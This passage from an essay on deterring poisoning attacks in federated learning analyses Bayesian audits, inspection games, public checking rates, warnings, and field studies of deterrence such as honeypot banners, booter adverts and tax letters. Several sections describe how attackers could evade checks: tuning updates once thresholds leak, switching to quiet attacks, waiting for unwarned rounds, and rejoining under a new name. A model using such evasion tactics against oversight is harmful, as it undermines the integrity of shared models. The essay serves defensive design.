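A thorough audit uses a lot of resources, but a lightweight one makes too many mistakes to justify a severe penalty. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. In each round, the server runs a lightweight test on the models of a few clients and updates its estimate of who is malicious. When the estimate is certain enough, the server stops training and audits the suspects thoroughly. They must hand over their training data and intermediate results so that the server can repeat their work. The server then removes the clients that fail and restores a clean model.

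The server uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a client is malicious. Suppose the lightweight test is wrong 10% of the time and the server initially assigns a client a 50% probability of being malicious. One flag raises that probability to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the server starts at 1%, which is more realistic, one flag raises it to 8%, two to 45% and three to 88%. Su and colleagues start at 50% for every client, which amounts to expecting half of them to be malicious.

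Their server tracks the probability of every possible combination of honest and malicious clients, and stops when one combination's probability passes a threshold such as 80%. There are 32 combinations with five clients and about 10¹⁵ with 50. But if the clients' starting probabilities and the test's errors are independent, the server can store just one probability per client, or 50 numbers, and multiply them to get the probability of any combination.

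A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses which client to test next. Its reward increases as it becomes more certain and decreases with each test. In simulations with one to four malicious clients out of five, it misjudged 5% to 9% of cases, compared with 11% to 13% when the server chose at random. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the individual differences could be due to chance. Over all 400 trials, the error rates were 7% and 12%, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

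| Malicious clients out of five | Overhead compared with costly audits alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% lower |
| 2 | 32.5% lower |
| 3 | 12% lower |
| 4 | Slightly higher |

Overhead here includes computing, payments to malicious clients, and the loss from leaking the model to them. Lightweight tests alone misjudged 35% to 40% of cases. The savings are largest when attackers are few, as is usual. However, the simulation assumes that a lightweight test takes 100 to 200 processor cycles, too few to read the parameters of even a modest neural network, so real savings would probably be smaller.

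The second stage also makes penalties fairer. Suppose the first audit has q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, as before, and the second has q = 0.98 and f = 0.02. If their errors are independent and the server penalises only clients that fail both, the combined rates are q = 0.882 and f = 0.001. The audit probability needed to deter an attacker with B = 4 barely changes, from 0.47 to 0.45, but an honest client's average loss falls from 0.24 to less than 0.005 per round. This matters most for a hospital with unusual patients, which the first audit may flag repeatedly.

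For that hospital, though, handing over patient records would defeat the purpose of federated learning. An independent auditor could repeat the training inside the hospital and report only the result. Su and colleagues also assume that malicious clients attack in every round and that no clients join or leave. An attacker who poisons only occasionally will pass most of the tests that need little computation, and if an attacker returns under a new name, the server can't connect them to the earlier evidence.

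### Paying clients to raise alarms

Clients can help check for poisoning. In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), each client keeps a small private test set and raises an alarm if the shared model does clearly worse on it than the client's own previous model. The server divides a fixed reward in proportion to each client's data quality, the amount of data it uses and the reliability of its alarms. If two clients share the reward and differ only in reliability, at 0.9 and 0.6, they receive 60% and 40% of it. The server bans clients after repeated penalties, but a banned client may rejoin if the server later judges it honest.

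These alarms use test data that the server doesn't have, but attackers can raise them too. If the models of the clients raising alarms differ widely in accuracy, the server ignores every client that stayed silent and goes back to the previous shared model. Two attackers could cause this by both raising an alarm, one with an accurate model and one with an inaccurate one. As with the reputation scores of Wehbi and colleagues, an attacker could also earn a good record before raising false alarms, because the reward formula treats reliability as fixed. A safer design would let an alarm trigger an audit but not decide by itself whose updates count.

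## Deciding what to announce

Checks and penalties deter only attackers who know about them. The server therefore has to decide what to say publicly about both, and how to make attackers believe it.

### The value of a public checking rate

In the secret equilibrium of the running example, the server checks 83% of rounds and attackers still strike in 20% of them. If the server instead commits publicly to a checking rate p_D, attackers can work out in advance whether an attack is worthwhile, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6 · p_D and uses resources worth 0.3.

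| Announced rate | Attacker's expected gain | Attacker's response | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | Attacks | −0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | Attacks | −0.56 |
| 80% | 0.02 | Attacks | −0.42 |
| 85% | −0.01 | Stays away | −0.10 |
| 100% | −0.10 | Stays away | −0.12 |

The server's payoff jumps at 83%, where attackers break even. Just above that rate they stay away, and the server loses only what its checks cost, c_D · (r_A − c_A)/Δ = 0.10. In the secret equilibrium it loses c_D · r_A/Δ = 0.16. The gain from commitment is the difference,

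c_D · c_A / Δ = 0.12 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.06

or $600 per round if a successful attack does $10,000 of damage.

The server checks barely more often than it did in secret, so the gain comes entirely from the change in the attackers' behaviour, as von Stengel shows for two-by-two games of this kind. At the break-even rate, the server expects to lose 0.40 in a round with an attack and 0.10 in a round without one. In the secret equilibrium, attackers attack in a fifth of rounds, so the average loss is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16. Announcing a slightly higher rate gives them a reason to stop, which lowers the loss to about 0.10.

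Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, assumed that the inspector can announce a randomised strategy in advance. The other player has promised to obey the rules, so it can't openly threaten to break them. A hospital in a federation is in the same position, since it can't realistically announce a plan to poison the model. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir also cover inspector leadership in their 2002 survey of inspection games.

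The server gets the leader's payoff only if attackers learn how often it checks. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that security models often treat the defender as the leader, on the assumption that attackers will observe the defence and react to it. Clients can't see every check, so the server has to publish its rate.

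The server gets most of the gain by promising to check every round. Its loss is then 0.12, only 0.02 more than at the best random rate, and it deters any attacker whose c_A is above 0.2. The promise is also easy to verify, because a single unchecked round shows that the server has broken it. A server that promises to check 83% of rounds will skip about one in six even when it keeps its promise.

Commitment can justify checks that wouldn't be worth running in secret. Suppose c_D were 0.7, more than the 0.6 a check saves when an attack is certain. A server with a secret rate would never check and would lose 0.80 per round, but by announcing an 83% rate it would lose only 0.58. Attackers would have more reason to doubt this promise, though, because every check would leave the server worse off even if they attacked.

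If the server has only a few checks, announcing the schedule delays attacks but doesn't prevent them. Take the earlier game with one check in three rounds, but suppose the server loses 0.5 when it catches an attack instead of gaining 1. In von Stengel's leadership game, the server announces the same schedule as before, with a 25% chance of checking in the first round, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. The attacker behaves honestly until the server has used its check, then attacks if any rounds are left. Half the time there are rounds left, so the server's expected loss is 0.5. Without commitment, the attacker sometimes risks attacking before the check is used, and the expected loss is 0.8.

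### Whether penalties reduce attacks

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed would make this mistake by assuming a fixed chance of meeting a patrol, because the police respond to how drivers behave. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), Tsebelis argued that raising penalties does not reduce offending. *Penalty and Crime* (1993) added two models with the same result, in which higher penalties changed what the police did but not the crime rate.

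The inspection game shows why. Suppose an attacker pays an expected fine F whenever it attacks a checked round. It now breaks even when

p_D = (r_A − c_A) / (Δ + F)

But the attack rate is still p_A = c_D/Δ, because that is the rate at which the server is indifferent between checking and not checking, and the server doesn't pay the fine.

| Expected fine F | Server checks | Attack rate in secret | Server's payoff in secret | Server's payoff if it announces its rate |
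|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 20% | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| 1.9 | 20% | 20% | −0.16 | −0.02 |

If the server keeps its checking rate secret, a heavier fine has the same effect as a higher c_A: the server checks less but ends up no better off. A server that announces its rate keeps the saving from running fewer checks, because nobody attacks.

In this example, the fine lets the server deter attackers with fewer checks, but it can't reduce attacks because the announcement has already stopped them. If the server can check only half the rounds, the fine does reduce attacks. Attackers strike every round without a fine, and the server loses 0.56 per round. With a fine slightly above 0.4, announcing a 50% checking rate deters them and reduces the loss to 0.06.

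The secret game also has exceptions. The hospital employee who can attack for 0.1 will attack every round if there is no fine. A fine above 0.1 makes attacks on checked rounds unprofitable and lowers the attack rate to 20%, but raising the fine further has no effect. The attack rate also changes if the server keeps the fine, because catching attackers then earns it money. The rate becomes c_D/(Δ + F), which is 12% when F is 0.4.

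Other researchers have disputed Tsebelis's conclusion. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls it misleading, particularly for tax evasion, arguing that the players' payoffs are not independent. A fine that goes to the tax authority would link them. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using findings from studies done mainly in the UK, and concludes that severe punishment may reduce offending but that rewards for obeying the law do so more reliably. The equivalent for a server is paying honest clients.

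If an announcement deters everyone, every client that the server flags is honest. Suppose the server audits each of ten hospitals in 83% of 500 rounds. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will raise about 208 false alarms across the ten hospitals. If it penalises only hospitals that also fail a second, thorough audit, which cut the rate to 0.1% in the earlier example, it will wrongly penalise a hospital about four times. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies an inspector that tells the inspectee about its procedures. Under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then obeys the rules, but the inspector's tests can still raise false alarms. A server should therefore announce a way to appeal along with its penalty.

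### Warnings about particular rounds

Suppose the server can check only half the rounds and has no way to fine anyone. If it announces nothing, attackers attack in every round and succeed half the time. The server loses 0.50 to attacks and 0.06 to checking, for a payoff of −0.56.

The server could instead issue a public warning before some rounds. If it warns truthfully, before every round it checks and no others, attackers stay away from those rounds but succeed 80% of the time in the rest. The server's payoff rises to −0.46.

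The server can do even better by also warning attackers in a fifth of the rounds it doesn't check. Out of 100 rounds, it then warns in 60 and checks 50 of those, or 83%, which is just enough to deter attackers. They attack only in the other 40. The server loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to attacks and 0.06 to checking, so its payoff is −0.38.

| Share of rounds the server can check | No warnings | Truthful warnings | Some false warnings |
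|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| 50% | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| 75% | −0.44 | −0.29 | −0.17 |

This is an example of Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed sender commits to a rule for choosing signals based on what it knows. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each signal implies and acts in its own interest. A 50% chance of a check in every round deters no attackers. With warnings, the server makes the same number of checks on average, but only in the 60% of rounds where it issues a warning, so the chance of a check in those rounds rises to 83%.

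The server can do this without misleading anyone. It can randomly pick 60% of rounds in which to warn, check each of those with probability 83%, and publish both numbers. The result is the same as before, and an attacker who sees a warning correctly believes there is an 83% chance of a check.

*Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar scheme for protecting wildlife. Drones look for poachers and can switch on their lights to signal that a patroller is on the way. The defender commits in advance to a randomized plan for placing drones and patrollers and to a rule for the lights. The lights sometimes come on when no patroller is responding, but poachers would have no reason to heed them if nobody ever responded.

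In their model, a drone may miss a poacher, and a poacher may fail to see the lights. The second kind of error has little effect on the server. If attackers overlook a tenth of the warnings and attack those rounds too, the server's payoff falls from −0.38 to −0.40, because it checks most of those rounds anyway.

The paper's main result is an algorithm that found better strategies than earlier methods in most of 342 test games. That result doesn't show how real poachers respond. A drone can also signal after it detects someone, whereas a server has to warn clients before they send their updates, when it can't yet detect whether anyone is attacking.

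### Attackers who learn or wait

The warnings in the example leave attackers exactly at break-even, which is risky if they have to learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who counts how often each signal has gone with each state of the world and acts on those counts. It proves an upper limit on how much the sender loses because the receiver has to learn the rule this way instead of knowing it. The limit falls as the receiver sees more rounds, and rises as the receiver's beliefs get closer to the point where it would change its action.

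Suppose an attacker has seen 30 rounds with warnings and later learned which of them the server checked. If the server warns in a fifth of unchecked rounds, the attacker has a 38% chance of counting fewer than 25 checks and wrongly concluding that attacking is worthwhile. If the server warns in only a tenth of unchecked rounds, it checks 91% of the rounds with warnings, and the chance of that mistake falls to 5%. When such mistakes are taken into account, the server's payoff is −0.45 under the first rule and −0.43 under the second, so it does better with fewer false warnings. Similarly, Probine and colleagues found that the best safety alert schemes for citizens who learn from experience used fewer signals and made the right response to each one clearer.

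A published checking rate needs a similar margin. If the true rate is 85%, an attacker who watches 100 rounds has about a one-in-three chance of seeing 83 or fewer checks, which would suggest that attacking is worthwhile. If the true rate is 95%, the attacker will almost never see so few.

A bigger problem is an attacker who can choose when to attack and needs to succeed only once. If the server checks half the rounds and issues no warnings, a single attack succeeds 50% of the time. With warnings, the attacker waits for a round without one, which takes two and a half rounds on average, and succeeds 80% of the time. **Warnings therefore make a successful attack more likely when the attacker is a hospital insider who takes part in every round.** They suit federations of phones better, because an attacker with only a few phones can't choose when the server selects them.

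The server can reduce this problem by omitting warnings only in rounds where poisoning is unlikely to last. In the running example, attacking an unchecked round isn't worthwhile if the damage has less than a 37.5% chance of surviving until release. If that were true of 40% of the rounds, the server could concentrate its warnings and checks on the other 60%. No round would then be worth attacking, and the server would lose only 0.06. But some recent backdoors have lasted for hundreds of rounds, so few servers could be confident that the damage would fade before release.

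### Why a bare statement fails

So far we have assumed that attackers believe whatever the server announces. But a server can say it is checking a round without doing so. If this claim deterred attackers, the server would make it in every round and skip the checks, so attackers would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

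*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) works through an example with honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract intruders. The defender labels each computer as normal or a decoy, and the attacker sees the label before deciding whether to attack. The attacker wants to hit normal computers and avoid decoys, and the defender wants the opposite. No equilibrium exists in which the defender always labels truthfully. In the equilibria the paper derives, the defender gives every computer the same label and the attacker ignores it.

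The actual share of decoys does affect the attacker. In one example, the defender's payoff rises sharply when decoys go from 40% to 41% of the network, because the attacker no longer gains by attacking. Similarly, a server that only claims to check 83% of rounds won't deter attackers unless they have some other reason to believe the claim.

Pawlick and Zhu also found that a deceptive defender sometimes does better when the attacker can detect deception. This may be because a claim is more believable if the attacker might detect a false one.

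Hiding past checks makes a limited number of them more effective, but it also prevents attackers from confirming that the server is keeping its promise. A server that decides randomly and independently in each round whether to check can avoid this trade-off by revealing each decision afterwards, since past decisions don't help anyone predict the next one.

Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the inspectee can verify. A server could use a public lottery number drawn after clients send their updates. If the last two digits are below 85, the server checks that round. Anyone can see which rounds it should have checked, but attackers can't know in advance. The server still has to show that it ran the checks, for example by giving its logs to an independent auditor.

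### Costly signals and binding promises

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a state to convince an adversary that it will fight. It can "burn money" by spending on something visible, such as military exercises, before the adversary challenges it. Or it can "burn bridges" by ensuring that backing down later would hurt it, for example by staking its reputation on a public threat.

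In one of their examples, a strong defender values a disputed object at 3 and a weak one values it at 0.8. A war lowers the defender's payoff by 1.5 whether it wins or loses, and it wins 60% of the time. The strong defender gains 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 by fighting, but the weak one would get 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02, so it gives up the object if challenged. A challenger who is certain that the defender will fight stays away 40% of the time, so the weak defender would gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by passing as strong. The strong defender must therefore burn at least 0.32 of its own payoff so that the weak one gains nothing by copying it.

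Burning bridges avoids this loss. Suppose a defender incurs a penalty s if it promises to fight and then backs down. A weak defender that makes the promise gains 0.32 on average from challengers who stay away, but it is challenged 60% of the time and then backs down, so its expected penalty is 0.6s. Bluffing therefore stops being worthwhile when s reaches about 0.53. A strong defender never incurs the penalty because it fights when challenged.

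The paper's new proposal is that the defending state commit to a rule for burning money before it learns whether it is strong or weak. The rule prevents a weak defender from imitating a strong one, so the signal only has to be visible, and burning the smallest available amount, 0.1 in the example, is enough. If the defender is likely to be strong, the cheapest rule is to burn money only when weak. When the chance of being strong is 80%, this reduces the average expense from 0.26 without commitment to 0.02.

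Sawada and colleagues prove that burning bridges is still better than their rule if the state can attach a large enough penalty to backing down, and that their rule is better otherwise. They suggest laws and automated systems as ways to bind the state, but leave for future work the case where it can partly escape its commitment.

A server might burn money by publicly buying the computers it needs for its checks. This would show that it can check, but not that it will. Computing accounts for only $200 of the $1,200 cost of a check, so even a server that has already paid for its computers avoids $1,000 in lost accuracy and harm to honest clients each time it skips one.

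A contract that penalises the server for skipping checks deals with this temptation directly. If an auditor examines 5% of rounds and the server owes a penalty for every missed check that the auditor finds, the penalty has to be at least

$1,200 / 0.05 = $24,000

The server pays the penalty only if it breaks its promise. Commitment is worth $600 per round in the running example, so the arrangement makes sense if the auditor charges less than that on average.

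Binding promises can also go wrong. In the model of Sawada and colleagues, a weak defender sometimes commits itself so firmly that it has to fight a war it would rather have avoided. A server could similarly promise a check and then find that it harms honest clients much more than expected. It could limit this risk by promising the check for 50 rounds at a time.

### Announcing the rate without disclosing the test

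Publishing how often the server checks is different from publishing how the check works. An attacker who knows the thresholds or has the server's test data can adjust an attack until it passes. This raises r_D, and the announced rate may then deter nobody.

| r_D after disclosure | Rate needed for deterrence | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 91% | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | 100% | −0.12 |
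| 0.4 | No rate is enough | −0.52 |

When r_D is 0.4, attackers benefit from attacking even if the server checks every round. The server then loses 0.40 to attacks and 0.12 to checking.

Disclosure raises r_D more for some checks than for others, and an operator can measure the increase by running the simulated attacks with and without the disclosed information. Disclosure would make some checks useless, such as Kuehne-Schlinkert's fingerprint audit, which a client can pass by answering from a clean copy of the model. Norm-bounding remains more effective, because the server shrinks every oversized update whether or not the attacker knows the limit.

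The operator should still choose its rate using the r_D for an attacker who knows the test, since thresholds can leak. If that r_D is 0.25, the server should announce a rate of at least 91% and keep the thresholds secret for extra protection.

| Information | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum checking rate | Publish | It deters only attackers who know it |
| Penalty and how to appeal | Publish | Honest clients also need to know |
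| Odds of using each check in a random mix | Can publish | The right odds make the attacks equally successful |
| Which rounds the server will check | Withhold until updates are in | Attackers would choose the other rounds |
| Thresholds and test data | Show only to an auditor | Attackers could adjust their updates to pass |
| Release date | Withhold | Attackers could poison the last rounds |

Withholding information can raise ethical objections. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu define deception broadly enough to include intentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. By that definition, keeping the thresholds secret is deception, but issuing false warnings at published odds arguably isn't. Hospitals that join a federation are partners as well as potential attackers, so the server should at least tell them what kind of information it is withholding. If the server flags a hospital,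 an auditor who knows the thresholds can review the case without revealing them.

### When to make the announcement

If attacks are plausible and the server can make its promise believable, it should announce its checking rate before training starts. In the running example, committing to a rate is worth $300,000 over 500 rounds, and waiting until round 100 to commit loses $60,000 of that.

The server should announce a minimum checking rate, such as "at least 90% of rounds", rather than an exact rate. It can then check more often when it becomes suspicious without contradicting the announcement.

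A server that has kept its checking rate secret can still announce it after detecting an attack. If setting up the auditor's contract would cost $30,000 and announcing the rate would save $600 per round, the announcement is worthwhile when more than 50 rounds remain. An actual penalty is also better evidence than a threat. But accomplices will learn that the server has found one of them, so it should first look for other malicious clients and restore a clean copy of the model. It can then say that it caught and penalised a client without saying which test exposed the attack.

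In some cases the server shouldn't announce anything. If c_A is above r_A, as it may be for large federations of phones, attackers never gain by attacking, and a server that committed to checking 83% of rounds would lose 0.10 per round with no benefit. If c_A is below r_D, attackers will attack however often the server checks, so announcing a checking rate won't deter them unless the server can also announce a penalty.

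A server that can check only half the rounds may also do better to stay silent if attackers think it checks more. While attackers stay away, the server loses 0.06 per round, compared with 0.56 if it publishes the true rate. This advantage lasts only until attackers work out how often the server really checks, so the server should use that time to add a fine to its contracts with clients. With an expected fine above 0.4, it can safely announce that it checks half the rounds.

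## What field studies show about warnings and random checks

The case for announcing checks assumes that attackers hear the announcement, believe it and weigh their chances against what they stand to lose. No published federated learning experiment appears to have tested this by telling some attackers about the checks and not others. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) comes closest. It describes an exercise in which people train a shared model on their own drawings, then deliberately poison it by mislabelling one class, first under plain averaging and then under FLTrust, and compare the results. Simulations suggest that a lone poisoner will achieve little under plain averaging, and that neither rule will help if everyone mislabels the same class. But the participants attack because they are told to, so the exercise can't show whether a warning would have stopped them.

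Evidence on deterrence has to come from outside federated learning, from warnings given to people who break into computers, buy attacks online or file tax returns.

### Warning banners on attacked computers

For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers at a large American university solely to attract intruders. Each computer rejected every login until the intruder had made a preset number of guesses, then let the intruder in. Some computers then displayed a banner stating that the system was monitored and that unauthorised use was prohibited and could lead to criminal penalties, while others displayed nothing. Intruders could keep returning for 30 days.

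The banner made visits shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of later visits. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, calls the effect on visit length small and rates warning banners "Ineffective". It reports that in the first experiment, the 42 computers with a banner had 520 incidents (12.4 per computer) and the 44 without one had 451 (10.3 per computer), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

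CrimeSolutions also summarises two later experiments, by Wilson and colleagues (2015) and Testa and colleagues (2017), with some of the same researchers.

| Experiment | Computers | Effect on number of visits | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues, first | 86 | None found | Shorter visits |
| Maimon and colleagues, second | 502 | None found | Shorter visits |
| Wilson and colleagues | 660 | None found | No fewer intruders entered commands on the first visit |
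| Testa and colleagues | 502 | Not reported | No change in browsing files or changing permissions |

The last row is probably not an independent replication. Testa and colleagues used 502 computers on 300 internet addresses over six months, as did Maimon and colleagues in their second experiment.

Wilson and colleagues' result is the most precise. A research brief by START (2015), a research consortium on terrorism, gives averages of 4.48 incidents per computer with a banner and 4.44 without. It also reports that among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to enter commands. This second comparison is weaker than it sounds because, if banners shorten visits, the warned intruders who stay for 50 seconds are no longer the same kind of people as the unwarned ones, even though the banners were randomly assigned.

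A shorter visit would do little to protect a federated learning server, since a single poisoned round can be enough to plant a backdoor. The server needs attackers to stay away altogether, and the banners did not achieve that. However, intruders saw the banner only after they had broken in, when they had already done most of the work. A server can announce its checks before an attacker buys any phones, and these experiments didn't test a warning that early.

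### Warnings that prompt hiding, and guards that intruders can see

Intruders may respond to a warning by covering their tracks. Maimon's lecture slides, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, describe an experiment that compared computers with a warning banner, surveillance software, both or neither. Among 190 of the computers, Maimon counted those where intruders had entered at least one command meant to hide the intrusion, such as deleting the command history.

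| Condition | Computers with a track-covering command |
|---|---|
| Neither | 57% |
| Software only | 51% |
| Banner only | 72% |
| Banner and software | 78% |

The slides describe such commands as 2.67 times more likely with both measures than with neither, but 2.67 is an odds ratio. The share of computers with such commands rose from 57% to 78%, a factor of 1.4. In another group of 268 computers mentioned in the slides, the banner apparently made no significant difference.

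If poisoners react in the same way, an announcement will lead some of them to switch from a blunt attack to a quiet one, so the server should set its published rate using an r_D measured against quiet attacks.

Another experiment in the slides used no written warning and instead varied who appeared to be logged in. Computers had an average of 18.5 intrusions each with nobody logged in, 23.8 with an ordinary user, and 4.3 with an administrator. With nine ordinary users logged in alongside the administrator, the average was 4.4. The slides give no margins of error for these averages, but the drop of about three-quarters with an administrator logged in is far larger than any drop seen with the banners.

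Intruders could check for themselves that an administrator was present, but the banner gave them only a claim. This is a reason to prefer announcements that outsiders can verify.

### People or programs

These findings depend on whether the intruders were people or bots. Maimon was confident that they were people. "These aren't 'BotNet' attacks," he told Roberts (2014), in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, citing the high share of human interaction. But in the experiment by Testa and colleagues, a computer let an intruder in only after 150 to 200 failed logins, and few people would type that many guesses by hand. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, note that other researchers have criticised the banner studies because they could not tell humans from bots.

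Automation could hide a real effect on people. Suppose programs that ignore text cause 95% of the incidents, and a banner deters half of the human intruders. Total incidents then fall by only 2.5%, too little for any of these experiments to detect. Automation could also create a false effect, because a script written to handle a particular response after login might fail when it receives a paragraph of legal text, ending the visit early without deterring anyone.

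Some evidence suggests that people heed warnings they read themselves. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some banners halved visits to a barely legal pornography website.

Announcing the server's policy might influence the person who rents a thousand hijacked phones, if that person sees it before the attack begins, but it won't affect the poisoning software running on them. An attacker that learns by trial and error, like those in the meta-Stackelberg experiments, responds to how often its attacks succeed, so it will eventually find the true checking rate whether or not the server publishes it. Attack software also keeps changing. Smaragdakis, Feldmann and Fiebig analysed three years of attacks on decoy computers and saw signs that attackers were moving beyond running scripts blindly.

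### Police adverts against attacks for hire

Police forces have tried warning people earlier, while they are still looking for a way to attack. Websites called booters charge $10 to $20 a month to flood chosen targets with internet traffic until they go offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for these services that such attacks were illegal.

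In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the effect using decoy machines that record attacks passing through them. They scaled weekly attack counts for the UK and the US to the same starting level and compared the trends.

| | Slope during 2017 | Slope during the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Attacks on the UK stopped growing while attacks on the US grew faster. In August, UK attacks jumped and began growing again. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

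This comparison of two countries had no random assignment, and other things happened at the same time. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old in connection with a major booter on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. Collier and colleagues link that sentencing to a 20% fall in attacks on the UK that lasted only three weeks. Moneva and Leukfeldt add that officers were also visiting potential attackers at home during this period, so the visits may explain part of the effect.

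Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the result would hold elsewhere. Dutch police coordinated seven advertising campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, and the study compared attacks on those countries with attacks on similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out useful effects. For Sweden, the estimate was a 3% increase, but the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of more than a third.

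I put more weight on the seven later campaigns than on the British one, but they differed in message as well as place. All the British adverts threatened legal consequences, while some of the later ones appealed to social disapproval, for instance by asking whether readers wanted to stop their friends from playing games. In an earlier trial of Dutch adverts, social messages attracted the most clicks, though they may not have prevented the most attacks.

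Booter customers tend to believe that what they are doing is harmless and effectively legal. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by contradicting this belief, rather than by changing anyone's estimate of the risk. If they are right, the result offers little support for the inspection game, in which attackers already know the rules and respond only to the odds. A server could still warn curious phone owners who don't realise that poisoning a model is serious, but a professional attacker or a hospital insider would learn nothing from the warning.

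### Takedowns, fake services and reprisals

Police have also backed their warnings with enforcement. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses. Collier and colleagues found that attacks then fell by about a third for ten weeks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 addresses. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which let customers register and then showed them a warning. In March 2023 it revealed the sites, so customers of any booter had reason to wonder whether the agency ran it. Police seized 13 more addresses that May.

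Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had very little effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back at new addresses, typically within a day, much as a banned client can rejoin under a new name. Losing an established name still hurt the sites, because the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

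Online discussions suggested that customers felt less safe and that some operators had left the market. The fake sites and the seizures were part of the same campaign, so nobody can say how much the fake sites contributed.

If the deterrent effect of an announcement fades within six weeks, it might last through the ten days of training for a phone model, but a federation of hospitals that trains for a year would need to renew it. Publishing the result of every check would renew the effect automatically.

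Announcing a success can also provoke retaliation. After Dutch police led the takedown of the booter Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in most of the countries that Collier and colleagues examined but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. They attribute the rise to reprisals against the police. A server operator who announces that a poisoner has been caught should expect some increase in attacks from people who had ignored the server.

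### Letters announcing tax audits

Tax experiments are easier to interpret because tax authorities know whom they are warning and can see what those people do next. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit*, studied 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in Minnesota who received a letter saying that their upcoming returns would be closely examined. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter increased their tax payments from the previous year, relative to those who got no letter. The response was much stronger among people with more opportunity to cheat, such as the self-employed.

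High-income taxpayers did the opposite and reported less tax than the comparison group, possibly because wealthy people with professional advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and open with a low figure. A sophisticated federated learning client might similarly use an announcement to work out how to prepare.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger experiment in Denmark. The researchers selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and had the tax authorities thoroughly audit a random half. The next year, the authorities sent some people in both halves a letter threatening an audit, either for certain or with a 50% chance. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could declare, and the certain threat had more effect than the 50% one. Neither changed what people declared of the income that employers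 and banks had already reported, on which they had barely cheated before.

Comparing the two letters is the closest this literature comes to testing a published checking rate. The running example has a sharp jump at 83% only because every attacker has the same costs. Real taxpayers vary, so some stop evading at a 50% chance of audit and others only when an audit is certain. If a server faces many different attackers, their response should be similarly gradual.

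Across many such trials, the effects are modest. Antinyan and Asatryan's meta-analysis, *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, finds that a simple reminder raises the share of people who comply by about 3 percentage points, and that mentioning audits or penalties adds about 3 more. They caution that the effects are probably short-lived and that selective publication inflates them.

Hospitals and banks in a federation resemble these taxpayers much more than phones do. But even a hospital's update is harder to check than a tax return, because a tax authority can compare a return with last year's, while a server often can't tell an honest update from a poisoned one.

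### People who attack despite a warning

The rule for false warnings in the previous section assumes that attackers stay away whenever a warning makes an attack unprofitable on average. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) tested such a rule in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*. Volunteers played insiders who chose a computer to attack in an online game. Some computers were monitored, and the game sometimes falsely claimed that one was. After seeing the message, the player could attack or withdraw.

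The volunteers attacked far more often than the theory predicted. Their behaviour was reproduced by a model of learning in which people judge each choice by similar situations they remember, instead of calculating the odds. Someone who has ignored a warning and got away with it will be more inclined to ignore the next one. The researchers proposed tailoring the warnings to each person's experience. A server would struggle to do this, because it doesn't know which clients are attackers or what they have learned from earlier rounds.

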